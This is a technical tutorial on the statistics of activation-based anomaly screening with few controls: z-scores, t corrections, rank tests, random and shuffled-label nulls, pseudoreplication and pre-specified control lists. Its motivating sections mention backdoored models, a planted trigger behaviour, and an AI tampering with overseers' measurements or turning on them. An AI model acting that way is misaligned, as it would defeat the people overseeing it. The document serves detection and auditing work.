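# Calibrating anomaly scores from model activations when there are few controls

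## What activation screening measures and why a score needs controls

Activation screening is a family of methods for finding unusual cases by examining the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. An auditor might use it to check whether a prompt sets off a hidden behaviour, whether a language model treats one company differently from its rivals, or whether somebody tampered with a model before releasing it. The auditor scores the case under suspicion, called the *candidate*, and compares its score with those of *controls*, which are cases of the same kind that the auditor believes lack the suspected property. The result is usually a z-score or a p-value, often based on only three to thirty controls. With so few, different ways of computing a p-value from the same scores can disagree by a factor of more than a hundred.

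### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. After any layer, each vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer removes it.

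An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and one token position. Screening methods often take it from the residual stream at the last token of a prompt, because by that point the model has processed the whole text.

A single number in that vector need not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions instead. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, wanted a score for whether a text breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a firm may keep personal data. They took ten pairs of texts, one text in each pair complying and the other violating, averaged the activations of the two groups separately, and subtracted one average from the other:

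$$d = \frac{\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}}{\lVert \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-} \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \langle a(x), d \rangle$$

Here $\bar a_{+}$ is the average activation of the complying texts, $\bar a_{-}$ is that of the violating texts, and $a(x)$ is the activation of a new text. The vector $d$ is a *concept direction*, and the score is the dot product, which measures how far the new activation extends along $d$. A *linear probe* also reduces an activation's thousands of numbers to one score. It requires more fitting because a regression or classifier learns a weight for each dimension from labelled examples, and the score is the weighted sum.

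The score reflects whatever separated the labelled examples, which may not be the property it is named after. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from the text or swapped it for another, their detector was just as accurate. The direction had captured a broad signal of wrongdoing rather than whether the case broke the given rule.

The scale of the score is arbitrary too. It depends on the model, the layer, the wording of the prompts, and both the length and the angle of the activation vector. If a company scores 1.6 on a direction for "favourable judgement", an auditor learns almost nothing from that until she knows how other companies score, because they might all score 1.6.

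### Inputs, concepts and whole models

The candidate can be a single input, as in mechanistic anomaly detection. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging when an AI produces outputs "for unusual reasons". The auditor has a set of trusted inputs, on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of unlabelled, untrusted inputs. The detector only has to register that the computation on a new input differs from what happens on the trusted set, so nobody has to understand how the model works. Researchers hope to use this where the output looks fine, for instance when an AI has tampered with the measurements its overseers rely on, or when it has behaved well throughout training and turns on its overseers once it could succeed.

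As a small version of the problem, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". They trained detectors on normal activations from trusted Alice prompts, then tested whether the detectors flagged the Bob prompts. One score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the trusted average, adjusted for how widely the trusted activations spread in each direction. The detectors worked well on some tasks and barely at all on others.

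An auditor can also screen concepts inside one model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, sorted prompts into 518 topic groups of ten to find topics that a suspect model handles strangely. They fine-tuned a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. The score was the mismatch that remained on other prompts. In one test, they had trained the suspect to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The Harry Potter group, whose prompts showed no such obsession, scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group.

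When the candidate is a whole model, the usual worry is that an attacker has planted a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger, during training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) opens with the question any such screen has to answer, which is whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones. NIST, the US standards institute, turns this question into a contest in *llm-pretrain-apr2024*. The twelve test models, all versions of Llama 2, are unlabeled, and entrants have to work out which half have a backdoor.

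### Why controls are scarce

Clean comparison models require a lot of computing resources, as the test sets in the NIST contest illustrate. The contest was part of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the June 2020 round had 1,200 image classifiers totalling 123 gigabytes. The language-model rounds of 2024 had between 23 and 147 models each, and 24 of those models filled 305 gigabytes. NIST gave entrants two practice models, both poisoned, and referred them to a public repository for clean ones. The repository's models have not gone through the organisers' fine-tuning, so they differ from the candidates in more than the absence of a backdoor.

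The shortage of controls matters because anomalous scores can have harmless causes. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout TrojAI, where detectors kept flagging networks that only made ordinary classification errors. Measuring how often this happens requires clean models with the same ordinary faults, and evaluations rarely have many. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. But a scanner with a 10% false positive rate would also flag none of 13 clean models about a quarter of the time.

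Haselhorst and colleagues also have to fine-tune a full reference model for every audit. They found a modest signal on politically sensitive topics in two Chinese models. To check that post-training does not produce such a signal in every model, they used one control, a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2.

Matched concepts are scarce for a different reason, which is that only so many exist. In *Value leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues had models advise a user who was considering investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. A reader's comment on the forum post about the paper points out that the test covered six companies in three phrasings. Anthropic seemed to get special treatment when compared with OpenAI alone. Across all six, Google tied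 with Anthropic for Claude's lowest estimate, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its lowest estimate when the company was Anthropic. The experiment measured answers, not activations, but an activation screen would have the same limit. With Anthropic as the candidate, only five controls remain, and there are few other leading AI companies to add.

Asking about the same six companies a thousand times does not fix this, because it makes each company's score more precise but doesn't add any companies. The number of *control units*, meaning independent controls, is what matters. In a comparison of companies, the unit is a company, however many prompts go into its score.

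Controls can be scarce even when the items being scored are single inputs. Prompts are easy to produce, but somebody has to know that the model handled a prompt normally before it can be trusted. For some of their scores, Johnston and colleagues had so few examples relative to the number of dimensions that they first had to project the data into a smaller space. They also took their trusted prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions and their test prompts from the hardest quarter, to mimic real oversight, where people can vouch for the easy cases and want help with the hard ones.

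### Ranking well and setting a threshold

To act on a score, an auditor needs a threshold above which she flags the candidate. The screen's *false positive rate* is the share of normal candidates that it flags. Its *power*, which papers on detectors usually call the true positive rate, is the probability that it flags a candidate that has the property. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

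AUROC measures only ranking. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, so it can't be used to choose a threshold. It also averages over the whole curve, including thresholds nobody would use because they would flag half of all normal cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, and 18.9% at 1%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with observable behaviour had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught 64% of cases under a 5% limit on false positives, below the 80% the study had required in advance.

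A screen is *calibrated* if its false positive rate on new normal cases matches the rate it was set to give, such as 5%. A screen can rank cases well without being calibrated. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a harmful-prompt detector so that it would flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. It then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. They had set the threshold using only 200 prompts, but they estimated that chance variation in that sample could explain a rate of about 9% at most. The higher rates show that the curated prompts were unsuitable controls for prompts from real users.

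Sadhu and colleagues found that their direction could still rank examples in a new domain even though its threshold did not carry over. When they built the direction from some collections of texts and tested it on one they had left out, the average AUROC was 0.728, well above chance but below the 0.849 they got with examples from the same collection. With a fixed threshold meant to catch 95% of violations, the false positive rate rose to between 77% and 94% across domains. They advise reusing the direction and resetting the threshold in each domain, which again requires trusted examples from that domain.

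### One candidate, five controls, three p-values

For example, an auditor might suspect that a language model favours one company. She would score the model's activations on prompts about that company along a direction for favourable judgement, and do the same for five comparable companies.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Candidate | 1.6 |
| Control 1 | 0.8 |
| Control 2 | 0.9 |
| Control 3 | 0.9 |
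| Control 4 | 1.1 |
| Control 5 | 1.3 |

The controls have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The *z-score* is the candidate's distance from the control mean, in control standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{1.6 - 1.0}{0.2} = 3.0$$

How unusual a score of three standard deviations is depends on the *null distribution*, the distribution the score would have if the candidate were normal. The auditor can't see the whole distribution. If she has chosen her controls well, she has five draws from it, and she must make assumptions about the rest. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null distribution, of a score at least as extreme as the one she observed. Since she suspects favouritism, not hostility, she counts only high scores as extreme, which makes the p-value one-sided.

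| Method | What it assumes or uses | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | A bell-shaped null whose mean and standard deviation are exactly 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.001 |
| t correction | A bell-shaped null whose mean and standard deviation are estimates from five controls | 0.026 |
| Rank | Only the fact that the candidate scored highest of six | 0.167 |

If the auditor believes the first figure, a normal company would score this high about once in 740 screenings, and she has something close to proof. By the second figure, it would happen once in 38 screenings, which might justify a closer look. By the third, it would happen once in six, the smallest p-value that ranking six scores can give. Only the first two methods flag the company at the usual 5% threshold, and only the normal curve does at 1%.

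The sections on z-scores and rank tests explain where these figures come from and when an auditor can rely on each. All three are valid only if the five companies are fair controls for the sixth, and no formula can correct the result if they are not.

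## Choosing the controls

A control is useful only if its score shows what the candidate's score could have been if the candidate were normal. The condition behind this is *exchangeability*. If the candidate is normal, swapping it with any control must leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. With $s_0$ for the candidate's score and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the controls' scores,

$$(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n) \overset{d}{=} (s_{\pi(0)}, s_{\pi(1)}, \dots, s_{\pi(n)})$$

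for every reordering $\pi$, where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". In the company example, a model that treats all six companies alike would then be equally likely to give any of them the highest score, which is why the rank method gives a p-value of one in six.

Exchangeable scores don't have to be independent. If the wording of the prompts raises all six scores together, swapping two companies still changes nothing. Exchangeability fails when a difference between the candidate and the controls, other than the suspected favouritism, affects the score. For example, the candidate may be more famous or have had kinder press coverage. The auditor can't detect such a difference from five control scores, so she has to justify exchangeability from what she knows about the companies and the prompts.

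Experimenters in other fields can often avoid that argument by assigning treatments at random. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, use the motto "sample size is where you randomise". In a screen like this, the company a model favours isn't randomly assigned, so exchangeability remains an assumption.

### Three clean models and 10,000 prompts

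Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 prompts through a suspect model and three clean ones. The clean models' average scores are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the suspect's is 1.2. Within each model, scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts.

Treating all 40,000 scores as independent puts the suspect more than 34 standard errors above the clean average. But the same calculation puts the clean model that averages 1.1 about 28 standard errors above the one that averages 0.9, because with this many prompts the difference between almost any two models is statistically significant.

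She claims that the suspect is unusual among models, so the control unit is a model and n is 3. The clean averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the suspect two standard deviations above their mean. A t-test for one new case against three controls gives a one-sided p-value of 0.11. Running 100,000 prompts would raise the first figure from 34 to about 109 standard errors but would not change the p-value.

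Counting prompts here is *pseudoreplication*, which means treating repeated measurements of the same few units as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example with two rats, measured ten times each, from a population whose true mean is 50. A test of whether the mean is 50 gives p = 0.00000027 if the sample size is taken as twenty measurements, and p = 0.287 if it is taken as two rats. When Lazic and colleagues checked 200 animal studies, they found this mistake in 46% of them, and only 22% had clearly used the right unit.

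Research on language models has the same problem, because it is easy to generate another thousand outputs. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against analysing 1,000 completions from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. Even a careful study can have far fewer independent units than rows of data. One measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has 670 rows but only 52 independent units.

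The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the model as the unit when a study compares models, and the prompt condition when it varies prompts within one model. So an auditor who asks whether one input is unusual for a given model can count prompts as controls, although ten paraphrases of one prompt are closer to one control than to ten. When a study has very few models, Lin recommends treating the result as describing only those models. Even a dozen or so models is few for standard methods. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests that treat 11 to 20 models as clusters produce 8% to 12% false positives when set to a 5% rate.

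*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that models may not be independent of each other either. Many share training text, and some descend from the same base model. Lazic describes an equivalent problem in animal experiments. If all the control animals come from one litter and all the treated animals from another, nobody can separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the litter. Similarly, three clean fine-tuned versions of Llama are closer to one control than to three when the suspect model is a version of Qwen, but they can be good controls for a fourth version of Llama, because their common ancestry affects all four scores alike.

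### What each kind of control can show

| Control | What it suggests if the candidate scores higher |
|---|---|
| Matched concepts, such as rival companies | The candidate stands out among things of its kind |
| Random concepts, built from unrelated examples | The candidate's examples share something the network responds to |
| Random directions | The candidate's direction matters more than an arbitrary one |
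| Covariance-matched random directions | It matters more than directions in which activations commonly vary |
| Shuffled labels | The labels matter, beyond the choice of examples and the fitting method |
| Randomly initialised networks | Training produced the signal |
| Clean sibling models | This model differs from others with a similar history |

Matched concepts produce false positives if they are less famous than the candidate or appear in blander prompts, because the candidate can then outscore them without having the suspected property. They hide real effects if they share that property. For example, if a model is biased towards every large American technology company, none of them will stand out against the others.

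Close matches can also be too hard because related concepts overlap inside the network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues note in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) that the directions for brown hair and black hair are often far from perpendicular. A direction an auditor builds for one company may therefore also respond to that company's closest rivals, which narrows the gap she is trying to measure.

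### Random concepts and TCAV

Kim and colleagues introduced an early and influential test that uses random examples, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures. She trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The *concept activation vector* $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. For each zebra picture $x$ she then computes

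$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation and $h$ is the network's output for "zebra" as a function of that activation. $S(x)$ is positive if moving the activation slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, gives a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the vector, typically 500 times, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless concept.

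This test is easier to pass than it looks. All 500 runs use the same striped pictures, zebra pictures and network, so adding runs makes the average more precise but adds no control concepts. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.51 differs significantly from 0.5 at the 5% level. Meaningless vectors may also score 0.5 on average, but a single one can score far from it. If moving in a given direction affects all zebra pictures in much the same way, a random vector will raise the zebra output for nearly all of them or nearly none, and so score close to 1 or 0.

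A better null comes from replacing the striped pictures with random ones, training a vector in the same way, and repeating this for many random sets. Each random set is one control unit. This control can still be too easy to beat, because pictures of striped things may share something else, such as an outdoor background, that random pictures lack.

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept activation vector falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples used to compute it. Experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models, with $N$ between 10 and 300, showed the same trend.

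The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, hardly fell as $N$ grew in most of their settings, because the score counts only the sign of $S(x)$, which keeps flipping for pictures with $S(x)$ near zero. When the supply of random examples is fixed, they recommend using one large batch for a stable vector, but averaging over several smaller batches for a stable score.

In a screen, each control vector therefore needs the same number of examples as the candidate's vector. If the candidate's vector uses 300 random examples and each control uses 30, the control vectors have about ten times the variance. Their scores may then spread too widely, making it too hard for the candidate to score above them. Wenkmann and Garreau held the concept's own examples fixed, so their $1/N$ result leaves out the uncertainty from having, say, only 50 pictures of stripes.

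### Random directions

A researcher makes a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescaling the result to the length of the candidate's direction. Most of the evidence on these controls comes from *steering* experiments, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations as it runs and measure how its output changes.

Random directions are usually too easy to outscore because they are almost perpendicular to the directions the network uses. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B that is 0.014, and *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the same value.

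Poorly matched controls can make ordinary errors look anomalous, as Lee and Heimersheim (2024) show in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Researchers had replaced GPT-2's activations with approximate copies made by sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions. The errors in the copies changed the model's predictions much more than random changes of the same size did, and one researcher called them pathological. Lee and Heimersheim instead compared the errors with random directions that had the same covariance as real activations, so they varied most where real activations do. The errors generally looked ordinary in this comparison, though the result varied by layer.

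Random directions also have effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, so one random direction can't serve as a zero baseline. In *CogBias* (2026), 100 random directions reduced a model's bias scores about as much as the learned "bias" directions did, so the learned directions may have worked only by disrupting the model.

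Drawing a random direction takes almost no compute, but testing it in a steering experiment means running the model again, so studies often use only a few. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random directions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses 20 for each null and, because 20 is so few, treats its comparison with the 97.5th percentile as descriptive. Random directions are controls for claims about directions inside one model, so drawing more of them does not help show that the model is unusual among models.

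### When a covariance-matched null saturates

Matching the covariance makes the scores of random directions harder to exceed, and in some models nearly impossible. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of a direction lay inside a "moral subspace" spanned by three directions built from moral texts. For covariance-matched random directions, the 95th percentile was 0.92 on a Qwen model and 0.36 on a Llama model. On Qwen, a direction would therefore have to lie almost entirely inside the subspace to look unusual. The null for the cosine between two directions was higher on both models, with 95th percentiles of 0.995 on Qwen and 0.90 on Llama, against 0.26 on OLMo-3.

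This happens because a few dimensions of the activations can be far larger than the rest. Suppose 999 of 1,000 dimensions have variance 1 and the other has variance 10,000. A covariance-matched draw that is one standard deviation from zero in the large dimension has about 91% of its squared length there. Two such draws point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. If the subspace also extends along the large dimension, almost every draw will project strongly onto the subspace. In the models Reblitz-Richardson studied, a single dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama, but only 1.4% in OLMo-3.

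The *participation ratio* gives a quick check for this:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes of the activations. The ratio estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. It was 1.0 on Qwen, 1.5 on Llama and 43 on OLMo-3.

Reblitz-Richardson's main repair is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation in a sample of activations with the same prompt format and token position, then recompute both the candidate directions and the null. This raised the participation ratio to 39 on Qwen and 89 on Llama. On OLMo-3, which didn't need the repair, the conclusion was the same with and without it.

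Another repair is to remove the largest dimensions altogether. In one case, this and standardisation led to opposite conclusions about whether the direction for refusing a request lay inside the moral subspace. After standardisation, the direction scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10, so it stood out. With the large dimensions removed, it scored 0.21, which was well below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. The conclusions differed because of the controls' scores, since the direction's own score barely changed.

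When this happens, Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or the token position instead of choosing between the repairs. Standardisation can also flatten real differences between dimensions, so it isn't a safe default. The evidence comes from one research programme and a few models, but the cause is simple enough that anyone using a covariance-matched null should check for it.

### Shuffled labels

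A shuffled-label control refits a direction with the same examples and method after shuffling the labels among the examples. It can catch effects that random directions miss. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, which made them much more likely to give that answer. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction that carried this cue while the model explained itself. In the strongest case, intervening on the direction had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random one with matched geometry, but a direction fitted to shuffled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

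Controls made by shuffling labels can also be too strict. Luo and colleagues built a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes, and its effect on their measure was 4.23. They compared it with three sets of 320 null directions, all scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount.

| Null | 95th percentile of effect | Directions above 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction |
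|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

At the threshold they had fixed in advance, the average effect passed against both kinds of random direction and failed against shuffled labels.

The last column explains why. The examples came in pairs, and the real direction is the average of the differences $d_i$ between the two activations in each pair. Shuffling flips the sign of each difference at random before averaging. Let $u$ be the real direction, scaled to length 1. With $n$ pairs, the shuffled average has a typical length of $\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square, and its part along $u$ has a typical size of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)/\sqrt{n}$. The researchers then rescale the shuffled vector for the experiment,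 so only the ratio matters, and $\sqrt{n}$ cancels:

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

$A$ approximates the standard deviation of the cosine between the shuffled and real directions, and adding more pairs does not shrink it. If most of each difference lies along $u$, the shuffled directions will point in nearly the same direction as the real one or nearly the opposite direction. Here $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. The four that beat the real direction all had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were close to being copies of it.

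The p-value is still valid if, under the null, the labels in each pair could equally well have been swapped. But failing the test doesn't show that the direction is meaningless, since some of the controls contained most of it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ and the distribution of cosines, which requires no further runs of the model. The same check would help with Eftekharizadeh's result, because a scrambled direction could reproduce most of an effect if it happened to line up with the real one.

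Shuffling must also keep each control unit intact. If an auditor has 50 prompts about each company, and the label belongs to the company, she has to give all 50 the same shuffled label. Shuffling prompts individually usually makes the null distribution too narrow and the control too easy to pass.

### Random networks and clean siblings

A randomly initialised network has the same architecture as the model but no training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends it as a control and lists variants that need less compute, such as reinitialising one block of the network, rotating the activations at random, or using a partly trained checkpoint. In the company example, an untrained network would be far too easy to beat. Training affects the scores of all six companies, so beating it is not evidence of favouritism towards one. An untrained network can be hard to beat when the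 property depends on which words are in the text, since probes can often detect such properties in random networks too.

The natural controls for testing a claim that somebody tampered with a model are clean siblings, ideally models that went through the same training except for the suspected step. If the siblings also skipped ordinary steps, as the public models in the NIST contest did, a detector could flag a candidate merely because it was fine-tuned. Siblings may also have inherited the tampering. If an attacker planted a backdoor in a base model, every model built on it may carry the same backdoor, and the suspect will then look normal among them.

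### Fixing the list before seeing the scores

Controls that are individually reasonable can still give a biased result if the auditor chooses among them after seeing their scores. Suppose ten companies would make defensible controls, the model treats the candidate normally, and all eleven scores are exchangeable. If the auditor picks five controls before seeing any scores, the candidate has a 1/6 (17%) chance of having the highest of the six scores.

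Now suppose she scores all ten and keeps the five lowest. The candidate comes out on top whenever it beats at least five of the ten, which happens with probability 6/11, or 55%. Few people would do this deliberately, but a milder version is easy to fall into. She might divide the ten into two sensible lists of five, one matched by size and one by industry, and report the list that makes the candidate look more unusual. The candidate tops at least one list with probability

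$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6} - \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.24$$

where 1/11 is the chance that it tops both. Dropping a control because its high score suggests that it has the property too also makes a false positive more likely. A developer who wants to clear its model can bias the result the other way by adding controls that score high.

Some recent studies guard against this by choosing their controls in advance. Eftekharizadeh used separate data to develop the methods and analysed each test set once. Luo and colleagues recorded every control direction before looking at any confirmation results, and kept all their failed runs. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) set a rule beforehand for matching the size of the controls to that of the real intervention. If a control didn't match, the study rejected the whole comparison instead of substituting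 a more convenient control.

For a screen with few controls, the auditor should write down and date four things before she computes any score:

1. The claim, and the control unit that follows from it.
2. A selection rule that doesn't depend on scores and that the candidate also satisfies. In the company example, this could be the six largest companies by revenue in one industry, according to a named ranking, provided the candidate is among them. If too many companies qualify, she draws from them at random and records the seed.
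3. The faults that would disqualify a company, such as a name that is also a common word. She checks all six for these, including the candidate, before scoring.
4. The prompts, the layer, the direction and the test.

She can then show the six names to a colleague who doesn't know which company is under suspicion. If the colleague can pick out that company because it is much larger or more famous than the rest, she should revise the list.

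Researchers sometimes discover only after computing the scores that a control is unsuitable, for instance because it is a subsidiary of the candidate. In that case, they can follow Lin's advice for departures from a plan, which is to report the original analysis alongside the revised one and give the reason for the change.

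## What a z-score means with three to thirty controls

Even if the five companies are fair controls and the scores of normal companies follow a bell curve, the curve's p-value of 0.001 is too small, because the auditor estimated the curve's mean and standard deviation from only five scores.

### The t correction for one new case

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the true mean and standard deviation of normal scores. If the candidate is normal, its score $x$ varies around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of the $n$ controls, $\bar x$, also varies around $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two:

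$$\mathrm{Var}(x - \bar x) = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The auditor doesn't know $\sigma$, so she uses the controls' standard deviation $s$ instead:

$$t = \frac{x - \bar x}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

If the scores are normal and independent, this follows Student's t distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal curve because $s$ is estimated with error. The subtraction cancels any shift common to all the scores.

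In the company example, $t = 0.6/(0.2 \times \sqrt{1.2}) = 2.74$ with four degrees of freedom, and the one-sided p-value is 0.026. Most of the correction comes from the uncertain spread. Allowing for the uncertain mean alone would raise the p-value only from 0.0013 to 0.0031. Because $s$ is in the denominator, an ordinary score looks extreme when $s$ happens to be much too small. With five controls, $s$ is below $\sigma$ about 59% of the time.

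Neuropsychologists faced the same problem when they compared one patient's test score with the scores of a few healthy people. Crawford and Howell (1998) proposed this t-test for that comparison in *Comparing an individual's test score against norms derived from small samples*.

The ordinary one-sample t-test is easy to confuse with this one, but it divides by $s/\sqrt{n}$. It would give $t = 6.7$ and a p-value of 0.0013 here, but that p-value is for a different hypothesis, that the average of all normal companies is 1.6. With enough controls, the one-sample test flags almost any candidate that isn't exactly average. For example, a candidate half a standard deviation above the mean of 30 controls would get a p-value of 0.005, although about 31% of normal cases score higher than that.

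### How often "z above 3" flags a normal case

The t distribution also gives the actual false positive rate of any z-score threshold. The nominal rate for "z above 3" is 0.135%, or about one in 740.

| Controls | True false positive rate | Multiple of the nominal rate | z needed for a true rate of 0.135% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1% | 45 | 22 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 19 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.94% | 7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 0.43% | 3.2 | 3.5 |
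| 30 | 0.31% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.18% | 1.3 | 3.1 |

These rates are exact if the null distribution is normal. With three controls, a three-sigma score is weaker evidence than the usual 5% standard requires. Thirty controls make the error tolerable for most purposes, though the three-sigma rule still flags more than twice as many non-anomalous cases as expected from a normal table.

The last column shows how high a score a strict standard requires. With five controls, a company would have to score about 2.45 before the auditor could claim a one-in-740 result, so she would miss any milder favouritism. To detect it at the same standard, she would have to add controls or use information about the spread from similar screens, as in "Pooling and shrinking variance estimates".

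These figures are all one-sided. If the auditor would have reported an unusually low score too, the candidate's p-value doubles from 0.026 to 0.052.

### How far five controls pin down the spread

For normal scores, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\text{ to }\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. With five controls, the interval runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times $s$. For the companies, that is 0.12 to 0.57. If the true spread is 0.12, the candidate is 5.0 standard deviations above the control mean, but if it is 0.57, the distance is only about 1.0. With three controls, the interval runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times $s$, and with thirty, from 0.80 to 1.34.

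A large enough effect can be clear even when the standard deviation is estimated from only a few controls. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports an average standardised effect of 4.94 for its original answer format, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the five random directions it used as controls. Even if the true standard deviation were 2.87 times as large, at 0.29, the choice of random direction could not explain an effect of 4.94.

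The auditor can also check how much her result depends on any one company, by leaving out each control in turn and recomputing.

| Control left out | Mean of the rest | Standard deviation | z | p with the t correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.050 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 (either one) | 1.025 | 0.22 | 2.6 | 0.052 |
| 1.1 | 0.975 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 0.043 |
| 1.3 | 0.925 | 0.13 | 5.4 | 0.009 |

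Removing the company that scored 1.3 changes z by far the most, nearly doubling it, but the auditor can't drop that company for scoring high.

The four controls that remain are mostly the same each time, so the range of 2.6 to 5.4 is not a confidence interval and can't show what result five different companies would have given. The check does show that the result at the 5% level is fragile, because leaving out either of the two companies that scored 0.9 moves the p-value just past the threshold.

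### When the candidate counts among its own controls

Small control groups make z-scores look more significant than they are, but a common way of computing z-scores makes them too small. Many screens calculate the mean and standard deviation from all the cases, including the candidate, and then give every case a z-score. A high-scoring candidate raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which lowers its own z-score.

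In the company example, the six scores together have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the candidate's z falls from 3.0 to 1.65. It could never have gone above 2.04, however much the model favoured the company. In a pool of $N$ values, no z-score can exceed

$$z_{\max} = \frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

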